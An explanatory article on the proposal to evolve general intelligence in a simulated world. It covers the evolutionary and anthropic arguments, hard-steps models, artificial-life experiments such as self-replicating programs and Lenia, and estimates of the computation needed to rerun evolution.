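# Evolving intelligence in a simulated world: the proposal, what it needs, and the open-ended evolution projects that have tried it

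## What is the proposal, and why might it work?

One proposed route to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at nearly every kind of mental work, is to evolve it. Programmers would build a simulated three-dimensional world, fill it with simple creatures that reproduce with small random errors, and leave it running until intelligent creatures appear. Natural selection produced intelligence on Earth without anyone understanding how it works, and proponents hope the same process can do so again inside a computer, so the programmers would not need to understand it either. Nobody has attempted this at full scale. Researchers have run much smaller worlds since the early 1990s, but these often stop producing anything new after a while.

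The most concrete version of the full-scale idea comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on AI forecasting, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). Kokotajlo imagines that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016, and asks what people could have built over the next five years with the ideas of the time. One answer is "Crystal Nights", named after a short story by Greg Egan. For readers who suspect that artificial neural networks lack some ingredient of true intelligence, and would still lack it at a trillion times the scale, Kokotajlo suggests searching for that ingredient the way evolution did.

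The proposal is to build a virtual world the size of a planet, with physics and graphics that are less than perfectly realistic but well beyond any video game. The world is seeded with primitive life-forms that differ widely in body and mental design. Each might carry a virtual genome, a library of code for constructing its body and mind, and parents might swap modular pieces of that code through sexual reproduction. The world then runs for a billion in-world years if necessary. On an estimate Kokotajlo borrows, this would take about a million times more computation than even his hypothetical trillionfold speed-up would provide, so the scenario includes a list of shortcuts. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that the speed-up would lead to AI that transforms the world, but that estimate covers five projects together and is only weak evidence about this one.

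Other researchers have proposed versions that can start on ordinary hardware. *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* (Hahm, 2022) explains how to evolve agents inside a game engine such as Unity. The agents all share one hand-built framework for general intelligence, which is a much richer starting point than a primitive life-form. Evolution varies the framework's settings along with the agents' bodies and senses. Everything in the world is made of virtual atoms, so a parent must eat the atoms that its offspring's body will need, and its own atoms return to the environment when it dies.

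Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues (2021), at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, propose in *The Ecosystem Path to General AI* to model the process that produced brains rather than a brain itself. Their simulator, Ecotwin, also runs on Unity. So far they have used it for small ecosystems. In one, the numbers of wolves, deer and grass rose and fell in the cycles that ecologists see in real predators and prey. In another, tiny crustaceans came to feed near the surface at night and hide in darker water by day, as real ones do.

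Horton, Francis and Sußenburger (2013), in *A Long Term Proposal to Simulate Consciousness in Artificial Life*, hoped to recruit millions of home computers. Each computer would host its own evolving population, creatures would occasionally migrate between computers over the internet, and the owners would take part by playing games with their creatures. The project differs from the others in its goal, which was creatures that behave as if they were conscious, and in its world, which was a network of linked locations without geometry. They left geometry out because they thought it only made a universe more complicated. They had a working prototype but reported no experiments of scientific interest yet.

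### How evolution works in a computer

Evolution needs variation, inheritance and selection: the members of a population differ, they pass their differences on to offspring, and some leave more offspring because of them. In a simulated world the members are agents, creatures that sense their surroundings, act, and can have offspring. An agent's genome is the inherited data that determine its body or behaviour, such as program code or the connection strengths of a neural network. Replicator is a broader term for anything in the world that copies itself with occasional errors, whether or not it has senses or a body.

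Suppose the agents in a stable population leave one surviving offspring each on average, and a copying error makes one agent slightly better at finding food, so its line averages 1.1. After fifty generations, that line would average about 117 members, compared with one for an ordinary line, though bad luck may well wipe it out in the first few generations, while it is rare. The next useful error could then occur in any of those 117 members, so improvements accumulate without a plan.

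The experimenter still has to decide how selection happens. One option is a fitness function, a score such as the distance an agent walks in a minute. The program runs the agents in rounds, breeds the top scorers and deletes the rest. This works well when the score captures what the experimenter wants. Hahm points out that there is no agreed score for intelligence even among humans, let alone across species, and a population selected on a single score is prone to evolve tricks that raise the score without making the agents more intelligent.

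The other option is natural selection in the world. There is no score, and agents leave descendants only if they find food, stay alive and reproduce. The experimenter no longer has to define intelligence, but the agents must be able to reproduce on their own and have some drive to do it. Selection also favours anything that produces more descendants, whether or not it involves intelligence. According to Hahm, such a world should at least produce increasingly prolific species, but a species can be prolific without being intelligent, as bacteria are. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the main analysis of the case for evolving intelligence, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that better brains use more energy and often slow an animal's growth, and that in a very deadly environment few animals live long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh these drawbacks. Kokotajlo would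 keep natural selection but design the world to reward intelligence, for example with monoliths that dispense food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle.

Agents may also learn during their lives, which serves a different purpose from evolution. In one of the Ecotwin studies, Strannegård and colleagues simulated goats in a field with green grass that was good for them, yellow grass that was bad for them and red grass that killed them. The goats could learn from experience, and some also carried a gene for a reflex against eating one of the colours. The gene against red grass came to dominate the population, since a goat that ate red grass died before it could learn to avoid it. The gene against yellow grass had no clear advantage over a gene that did nothing, since goats could learn to leave yellow grass alone.

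Agents are part of one another's environment too. Faster wolves make life harder for deer, and faster deer make it harder for wolves. This process, called coevolution, is a large part of the reason to hope that a simulated world could keep getting harder for its inhabitants without an experimenter's help. Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things and never settles into a final state, though researchers' definitions vary. A run has stalled when it stops producing the kind of novelty or complexity its makers measure.

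### The argument from evolution

One reason to expect a simulated world to evolve intelligence is that evolution has already produced it in nature. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), comparing AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible well before people managed it. He also thought evolution had reached intelligence more than once, because octopuses and squid developed large brains and good eyes on a branch that split from ours when animals had little more than a nerve net. He concluded that if something has evolved, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult.

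Moravec's own proposal was to use computers about a million times faster, with human equivalence perhaps by the next decade. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a note on an early version of his essay in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas of the time. Artificial evolution partly answers that objection, because mutation and selection can produce designs that nobody has thought of.

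The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in two premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes them roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

"AI" here means AI of at least human level, and "before long" means within centuries. The second premise is based on the idea that people have some foresight and evolution has none, so people should be able to produce intelligence faster. Chalmers also lists possible objections. Evolution may have had supernatural help, a history too complicated to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He answers some of these by specifying that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Few scientists will object to ruling out supernatural help, but luck is harder to rule out.

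Shulman and Bostrom reworked the argument to make the role of luck explicit. Their first premise is the same as Chalmers's. Their second is that if evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. In the non-hard case they have in mind, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life evolve such brains. They derive two separate arguments from these premises.

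The argument from problem difficulty adds the premise that anything non-hard for evolution cannot be extremely difficult for engineers, so they will achieve it before too long, by whatever method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms adds the premise that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation natural selection did to produce human beings. Running evolution on those computers should then produce human-level intelligence.

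The plan in Crystal Nights depends on the argument from evolutionary algorithms. The argument from problem difficulty is not enough, because someone can accept that intelligence is not too hard to find, and expect engineers to find it, but still think a simulated planet is a hopeless place to look. Shulman and Bostrom lean toward this view. They think a straightforward rerun of evolution would remain out of reach even after another century of hardware progress, and they doubt that cleverer search can close the gap. They are also cautious about the argument from problem difficulty, since it requires a reason other than evolution to trust engineers' skill, and anyone who trusts that skill enough doesn't need an argument from evolution.

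Both arguments fail if human intelligence was a fluke. If Earth was one lucky planet among a vast number, the project may have to simulate a vast number of planets.

### The selection effect

Earth's history may be no evidence that evolving intelligence is easy, although it looks like strong evidence. Shulman and Bostrom contrast the case where it is not hard with one where workable designs for intelligence are so rare, and the evolutionary paths to them so full of gaps, that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever evolves it. In both cases, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, because the event also produced its observers, who were bound to find that it had happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the problem as a reason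 to treat even this widely used argument with care.

Philosophers have not settled how to reason under such an effect, and the two leading approaches give different answers. Shulman and Bostrom introduce them with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows all this and then learns that her room is among the first ten. What should she believe about the coin?

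Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random draw from all the observers of some chosen kind who actually exist. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Once she sees that her room is one of the first ten, she should think heads a hundred times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101, because everyone has such a room on heads and only one person in a hundred does on tails.

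Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence for whichever hypothesis has more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so she starts out favouring tails by a hundred to one. Her room number favours heads by the same factor, so the two cancel and her probability for heads is one half.

SIA favors the evolutionary argument so strongly that the biological evidence hardly matters. Easy evolution would produce observers like us on about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets as hard evolution would, and SIA multiplies the odds of easy evolution by that number. Shulman and Bostrom remark that even if all the ordinary evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable, a follower of SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution is not hard. They then consider that humans arrived late, that the sky looks empty,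 and that most observers like us might live in computer simulations. Even with these complications, under SIA intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

This is a strong conclusion to reach by reasoning alone. The same reasoning would require anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a critique of SIA, finds several of the arguments for it flawed or at best inconclusive. With SSA alone, we cannot tell from the fact that humans evolved whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Other facts about life on Earth can still be evidence on this question, as long as observers were not bound to find them.

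### What the record on Earth can add

Complex learning, memory and tool use evolved separately in octopuses, crows, ravens and elephants, as well as on our own branch. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Crows and ravens branched off from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom take this convergent evolution as evidence that getting from the first simple nervous systems to a crow's brain did not take extraordinary luck. Our own branch could not provide this evidence, because any observers would find that their ancestors had evolved whatever intelligence requires, however unlikely that was.

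The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses and other animals is evidence only about the steps between the first neurons and human-level intelligence. No other living species has reached the human level. Perhaps that last stretch is hard, or perhaps the first species to cross it takes over the niche and shuts out the rest. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that does not extend to human-level thought, much as chess programs beat people at chess but are of little use for anything else. And all these animals inherited their neurons from the same early ancestors, so they don't show that neurons evolve easily. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but always with the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had.

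The timing of evolution on Earth is less encouraging evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve is similar to the time Earth can support life. The first is about 4 billion years, and the second is about 5.5 billion on the figures Shulman and Bostrom use. Nothing obvious ties the pace of evolution to the lifetime of the Sun, so the typical time that intelligence needs could be far shorter than the habitable period or far longer. If it were far shorter, humans should have evolved much earlier. Carter concluded that it is far longer and that Earth was lucky. The dates alone are weak evidence, though. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, calculates that they give odds of only 3 to 2 in favour of intelligence being rare.

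Carter traced the improbability to a few "hard steps", each of which would typically take longer than the planet has. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* grows as *tⁿ*. So among the planets that succeed, the share that finish by an earlier time *tₑ* is (*tₑ*/*t₀*)ⁿ, where *t₀* is the whole habitable period. When *n* is large, nearly all of them finish close to the end of that period. Earth succeeded with about a billion years left. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps only 21% of successful planets would be as early as ours, and hundreds of hard steps can be ruled out.

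The estimated number of hard steps depends on how long Earth has left. Carter first allowed one or two, taking the Sun's full lifetime as the limit. Later, shorter estimates of that limit allowed more, as the title of *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) suggests. More recently, *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) lengthened the estimate again, finding that land plants could last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years if rock weathering depends only weakly on temperature or strongly on carbon dioxide. With that much time left, Hanson's 21% falls to roughly 10%, which suggests fewer hard steps.

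A few steps could still be enormously hard. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson, in which a burglar has one hour to pick five locks and we hear only about the successful attempts. The locks normally take anywhere from under a minute to a hundred hours. In the successful attempts, the hardest locks all took about the same fraction of an hour, because anything slower would have ended in failure. The same would be true of a lock that normally takes a million years. Shulman and Bostrom do infer from the timing, with high confidence, that at most one hard step falls within the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

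Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. Carter dismissed quick evolution because he could think of no reason for a long delay. Mills and colleagues suggest that the planet was not fit for the next stage for most of its history. Animals, for example, could not appear until the air and water suited them. Other lineages may also have taken the steps that seem to have happened only once and then died out, or the first to succeed may have crowded out later attempts. They do not claim to have refuted Carter, only to have a testable alternative. If it is correct, a simulation could avoid the wait for a suitable environment, because its programmers can start with breathable air.

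Even if the steps were hard, a simulation might skip most of them. According to Mills and colleagues, the five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The first four came before brains, and a simulation that starts with simple animals would not have to repeat them.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". SIA supports it strongly, and SSA gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support. They concede that without SIA the evidence remains consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. For anyone building a world, much of the remaining doubt concerns the creatures placed in it at the start. In slides for a talk, Shulman gives three possible explanations for the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level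 intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm-like ancestor, a hard step may separate human minds from those of other clever animals, or the ancestor's brain may have been a lucky design that was easy to extend. If the ancestor's brain was lucky, programmers who write their own primitive creatures can't count on the same luck. Their world could also fill up early with creatures whose nervous systems do not lead to higher intelligence, leaving no room for a better kind. Shulman and Bostrom admit that Earth's timeline cannot show how often that happens.

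## What must be in place before such a world can start?

Evolution cannot begin in a simulated world until the programmers supply a replicator, a usable genome and limited resources. Rich physics, room for brains to grow and perhaps learning give intelligence a chance to improve survival and reproduction.

### What fails without each prerequisite

If nothing in the world makes copies of itself, there are no descendants to select among. A replicator also has to survive until it has reproduced. The mathematician John von Neumann designed self-copying patterns for a grid of cells. They could evolve in theory, but in practice they are too fragile. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, points out that they cannot repair themselves and that a neighbour can easily disrupt them.

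The genome has to tolerate errors, because a lineage gets stuck with the design it has if nearly every mutation kills. Parents must also be able to produce offspring more complex than themselves. In von Neumann's solution, which living cells share, the parent follows its inherited description as instructions for building the offspring, and also copies the description into the offspring without interpreting it. A mutation that adds to the description can then produce a more complex offspring, which passes the addition on.

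An experiment with very small programs shows why a genome needs to tolerate mutations and have spare room. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes a world initially filled with random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, an 8-bit microprocessor. Programs ran in pairs in a shared memory, and a program that correctly computed an assigned polynomial got more chances to run. The earliest self-copying programs copied their code two bytes at a time, which took up all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic. As they spread, the population could compute fewer polynomials. Then a replicator that used a single block-copy instruction took over. It needed only a few bytes for copying, so most mutations did it no harm, and arithmetic could evolve in the rest. In a world of animals, a genome that fixed the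 number of neurons would similarly limit brains.

Resources have to be limited. Hahm imagines an endless plane with food on it, where agents that had eaten everything nearby would move on and have no reason to improve. If reproduction also took no energy, the world would fill with simple creatures that did little but reproduce. But if conditions are too harsh, everything dies.

The physics must contain something worth sensing and planning for. If food lies everywhere, an agent that remembers where it found some eats no better than one that wanders. Taylor complains that much of the work on digital evolution has concentrated on information processing, such as solving logic problems, although some of the most remarkable events in the history of life were the appearance of new ways of sensing the world and acting on it. Richer physics requires more computation, which limits how rich a designer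 can make it.

The need for agents to learn during their lives is more debatable. Hahm adopts AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. By this definition, a species whose members never learn would not be intelligent, however well its reflexes suited its surroundings. But the designer may not have to build in learning, because it could evolve as long as the genome can describe a brain that changes with experience.

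### Does someone have to write the first replicator?

Tierra, the best-known early world of self-copying programs, started from an ancestor its maker wrote by hand, and most later worlds have also started with reproduction built in. One hint that this might be unnecessary came from the computer scientist John Koza, who, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts, found self-copying Lisp programs by random search.

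In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a larger scale. They started with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in a language with ten instructions. The instructions move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and mark the ends of loops. Any other byte does nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single 128-byte program for a limited number of steps, and splits the result back into two programs. Code and data occupy the same bytes, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. There is no fitness function and no command for reproducing, so a program multiplies only if running it happens to write its own code over its partner's.

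Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The team detected takeovers by compressing the population, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. One replicator reads the same forwards and backwards, so when it copies itself onto its partner in reverse, one instruction per loop, the copy works just as well.

To check whether the winning programs had been there from the start, the team stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found only 3 takeovers. A replicator might have been present and failed to spread in that time, so they also planted a hand-written one in each of 1,000 populations. It took over in 22% of them. Together, these figures suggest that only one or two populations in a hundred began with a replicator, far too few to explain the 40% takeover rate. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, and rose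 to roughly 50% when the team also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

Two members of the team, with three other researchers, have since revised that conclusion. Compression reveals a replicator only once it has taken over, so Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests programs one at a time. It runs each program against random partners for five generations and checks how many of its bytes survive. The interacting population went through about 5 million programs, on average, before the first replicator appeared. Drawing programs at random, with every byte value equally likely, took 29 million. But most byte values do nothing in this language, and random drawing took only 450,000 when half the bytes drawn were instructions. Adding the number 64 to the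 values that made up that half, which makes it easier to set the two pointers at matching places in the two 64-byte programs, reduced the figure to 94,000, about a fiftieth of the interacting population's.

The tuned mix found a replicator after 1.9 million programs even when each byte had only a 1 in 200 chance of changing. This test allows a fairer comparison with interaction, which changes far fewer bytes at once than drawing whole new programs does. Interaction therefore does not especially help to find the first replicator, although a replicator still needs it to spread.

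The length of the shortest replicator seems to matter a great deal to whether one arises by itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. No replicator arose by itself there or in a variant where 25 bytes are enough, though planted replicators often spread quickly in both. A creature with a body, a gut and a way of giving birth presumably needs a much longer description, so a three-dimensional world of animals will almost certainly have to be seeded. This is a small loss for a project meant to evolve intelligence, since replication began long before brains existed.

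A seed can still fail, even if it copies itself at first. Coreworld, a 1990 system in which programs shared one memory, started with a working replicator, but the replicator's copying errors eventually drove it extinct. A poor seed may also improve. When Cicala and colleagues disabled the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, a more complicated replicator with its own loop evolved and replaced the wasteful early ones. This happened reliably only when programs earned more chances to run by computing polynomials. Without that reward, the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

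### Do bodies have to be defined in advance?

Most proposals leave it to the programmers to decide what a body is. Cellular automata offer a way around this. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule, and the best known is John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell turns on or off depending on how many of its neighbours are on. Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, made this smooth. Each cell in Lenia holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step the program takes a weighted average of the cells around it, then raises the number a little if the average is close to a preferred value and lowers it otherwise:

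*A* ← *A* + *dt* · *G*(*K* ∗ *A*), kept between 0 and 1

Here *A* is the grid, *K* ∗ *A* is the weighted average around each cell, *G* is the rule for growth or decline, and *dt* is a small time step. With the right settings, a blob of cells holds its shape and glides across the grid like a microscopic organism. Chan catalogued more than 400 "species" in 18 families, and *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (2020) added patterns that replicate. The code contains no definition of a creature, so an individual is only a pattern that persists.

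These individuals are hard to find because most settings produce an empty grid or a pattern that spreads over all of it. *Continuous Game of Life* (Guillet and Jülicher, 2026) notes that even the stable gliders readily vanish or explode when they meet something. Different species also cannot share a world, because the same settings apply to the whole grid.

*Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Chan, 2023) dealt with the last problem by giving each location its own settings, which serve as a local genome. Chan started with a self-replicating species and let it mutate with no outside selection. At high mutation rates, a variety of new patterns appeared, and then fast-expanding ones covered the world. To penalise patterns that grew too large, Chan then altered the genes in their interiors. In runs with this penalty, either all the patterns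 died out or another kind of expanding pattern evaded the penalty and took over.

*Flow-Lenia* (2022) addresses the problem by changing the physics so that mass is conserved. In Lenia, matter appears when a cell's number rises and disappears when it falls, but in Flow-Lenia the total never changes. The growth rule instead moves matter towards more attractive cells and away from crowded ones. A pattern therefore cannot keep growing or fade to nothing. In a longer journal version, also titled *Flow-Lenia*, Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) ran the same 105 random sets of rules in both systems. Most gave compact patterns in Flow-Lenia and empty or exploding ones in Lenia.

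Moving matter can also carry its settings with it, so several species can live in one world. When matter with different settings arrives in the same cell, the program picks one set at random, favouring the larger inflow. A creature can therefore convert another's matter to its own kind, which is the only way it can grow in the basic version. Over half a million steps, Plantec and colleagues saw lineages branch, spread and die out.

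They also expected scarcity to make evolution more active. In one version, creatures steadily lost mass and had to find food. Once the team corrected for the total mass in the world, this version scored lower on average than the basic one on measures of how long variants last and how much they spread. This suggests that adding more scarcity need not help, but not that limited resources are unnecessary, because creatures in the basic version already compete for a fixed supply of matter. Guillet and Jülicher had more success in their own system with a shared resource that growth uses up and decay releases. A crowded population then settled by itself at the boundary between sparse and dense, where the patterns look most lifelike.

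Leaving bodies undefined makes it hard to say what an organism is. Plantec and colleagues counted every distinct set of settings as a species, so two sets with a minute difference count separately even if they behave identically. They often saw stable structures that looked like one creature but contained parts with different settings. Inheritance is just as unclear, because a patch of matter can get its settings from whatever flowed into it, and in Chan's worlds neighbouring genomes blend towards an average, so there may be no definite parent. An experimenter can follow selection among ordinary agents by counting offspring, but in these worlds someone first has to decide which patterns are individuals. Plantec and colleagues suggest treating a cluster of similar settings that change together as a species.

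Some Flow-Lenia creatures can find their way past obstacles or follow a chemical trail to its source, but they came from a separate experiment in which the team used a fitness function to tune the rules. In the free-running worlds, the team describes competition and something like symbiosis, but no learning.

### What to build in

Hahm's design for evolving agents in a game engine builds in far more. It is a plan, not an experiment, but it states the designer's choices unusually clearly.

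| Part of the design | What the designer fixes | What evolution can change |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | Types of atom, their exchange rates, and the working parts available | Body shape, and which sensors and moving parts an agent has |
| Metabolism | Conservation of atoms and the energy cost of activity | Which bodily needs an agent monitors |
| Mutation | The operations that alter and combine genomes | Possibly, which of these operations a species uses |
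| Reproduction | The ability and the drive to reproduce, and its cost in atoms | How well agents survive and earn the atoms they need |
| Minds | One general framework for learning and reasoning | Settings such as decision thresholds and memory |

A light receptor, for example, might take two red and two green atoms to build. The designer also has to program light, along with any smells and sounds, because a simulation contains none by default and no agent can evolve an organ for a signal that does not exist. Motivation comes from the body. When energy runs low or something damages a limb, a body part sends the mind a sensation and a desire to fix the problem. Evolution can add or remove such parts, but every agent must keep the drive to reproduce. The first organism could be very simple, with a body that moves, a sense of touch or a small eye, a mouth and stomach, and an organ for asexual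 reproduction.

Every part a designer builds in saves evolution the work of finding it, but may also rule out something better. According to Hahm, the choice of what can vary limits which species can ever evolve, but with too many options the simulation wastes computation on offspring whose minds and bodies do not fit together. Taylor gives an example from Tierra, where programs cannot write over one another's memory. This protection let evolution continue for much longer than in Core War, an earlier system without it, but also gave the programs fewer ways to affect each other. Chan has a similar worry that mass conservation, which gets rid of exploding patterns, may make the system less creative.

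Cicala and colleagues tested the trade-off by replacing evolved copying with an automatic process that made exact copies, leaving the rest of the world unchanged. The programs then solved more of the harder polynomials, because they could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic and never garbled their own code. When copying had to evolve, populations reached the same solutions from a wider variety of ancestors, but this variety did not help them solve more. However, the experimenters had chosen all the polynomials in advance, so the test could not reward useful abilities they had not specified.

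For a project aimed at intelligence, this is a good argument for building in reproduction and leaving the genome free to describe brains, but a much weaker one for building in the mind. A hand-written framework for intelligence could easily lack the ingredient that Crystal Nights is meant to find.

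## How much computation would it take to rerun evolution?

The best-known estimate is that animal brains have done the equivalent of about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations since nervous systems evolved. That is about 200 trillion times as many as the largest AI training run for which a figure is public. Other estimates are billions of times higher, mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Simulating the world around the brains would take additional computation. But most of the animals that ever lived may have had nothing to do with the evolution of intelligence, and a simulation could leave them out.

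The estimates use two units with similar names. FLOP measure the amount of computation, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOPS measure speed, in operations per second.

### Adding up the brains

Shulman and Bostrom began with insects, which make up much of the animal life on land. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. The figure per insect is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Adding another factor of ten for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans add little, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with under 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

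The estimate also depends on how much computation it takes to simulate one neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide each neuron into compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as that. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units could take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model. Finally, to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than real time.

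Shulman and Bostrom report that all this would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The high figure follows from their inputs:

10²⁵ neurons × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per neuron × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOPS

The low figure does not. Their cheapest kind of model costs about 1 FLOPS per neuron, which gives

10²⁵ neurons × 1 FLOPS per neuron × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOPS

This is a thousand times the reported 10³¹. To match that figure, the computer could perform only one operation on each neuron every 17 minutes of the animal's life.

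The correction strengthens their argument that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS. At the rate they quote, a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, a century would multiply that by about 10¹⁵. The result would just reach their published low figure, but it would be only a thousandth of the corrected one.

The other well-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when people will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared the computation that training might need with six biological quantities. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the total computation performed by animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. It would be the right figure if human designs and training methods were only about as efficient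 as natural selection. Cotra gave this possibility a weight of 10%, and many readers have used the anchor as an upper limit.

Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022), quotes the calculation in full. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as small-brained as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOPS. Somewhere between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive today, and Cotra took 10²¹ as the typical population throughout the period. The first neurons appeared at least 600 million years ago, which is about 10¹⁶ seconds. So:

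10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra's figure is a total and Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed, so they can't be compared directly. Shulman and Bostrom's computer would run for a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, which makes their corrected range 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Both calculations have the world's brains doing 10²⁵ operations in each second of evolution. The low end of the range is three times Cotra's figure because the calculations let evolution run for different lengths of time and round differently.

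The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on two differences that happen to cancel out. Shulman and Bostrom's low end allows one operation per second for each neuron. Cotra allows more than thirty for each neuron in a worm with about 300, but assumes correspondingly fewer neurons in total. Even for the human brain, the best-studied case, Joe Carlsmith's report on brain computation for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gives a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS on one of its main methods, and there is no reason to think that anyone knows the figure for worms more precisely. The observation selection effect could also raise the total, by up to a millionfold on one estimate, if Earth was lucky to evolve intelligence.

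### The cost of the world

Sempere's objection to the anchor is that a simulation also has to compute the environment, because neurons respond to what an animal senses. The program AlphaGo, for example, could not have learned to play Go unless its designers had simulated the board as well as the player. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a planet might take a great deal, and Cotra's total includes no separate allowance for it.

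Sempere thinks that Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a landscape of blocks, needs a machine of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS. He also mentions a £1.2 billion supercomputer, used only to simulate the atmosphere, that can do 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation such worlds would add over a billion years. One Minecraft machine would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and an older computer that simulated the global atmosphere would add 4 × 10²⁹. The
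second figure is too high, because that computer simulated a day of weather in 25 minutes. Both amounts are negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

But a machine running Minecraft is meant for a handful of players, not for 10²¹ worms. If every worm needed its own machine, simulating the world would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating the brains.

The highest figure comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, whose reasoning is that natural selection acts on DNA, so a true upper limit has to include the molecules. The calculation allows 10²⁸ atoms for each of ten billion people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and charges one FLOP per atom per second:

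10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms × 10⁶ × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that one FLOP per atom is almost certainly far too low. Programs that simulate molecules usually move every atom in steps of about a quadrillionth of a second, which alone would add about fifteen zeros to the estimate. Either way, the simulation would take too much computation ever to run. That is an obstacle only if intelligence cannot evolve without realistic chemistry, which Shulman and Bostrom think is unlikely. They expect an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning, instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight, to work better than a copy of nature.

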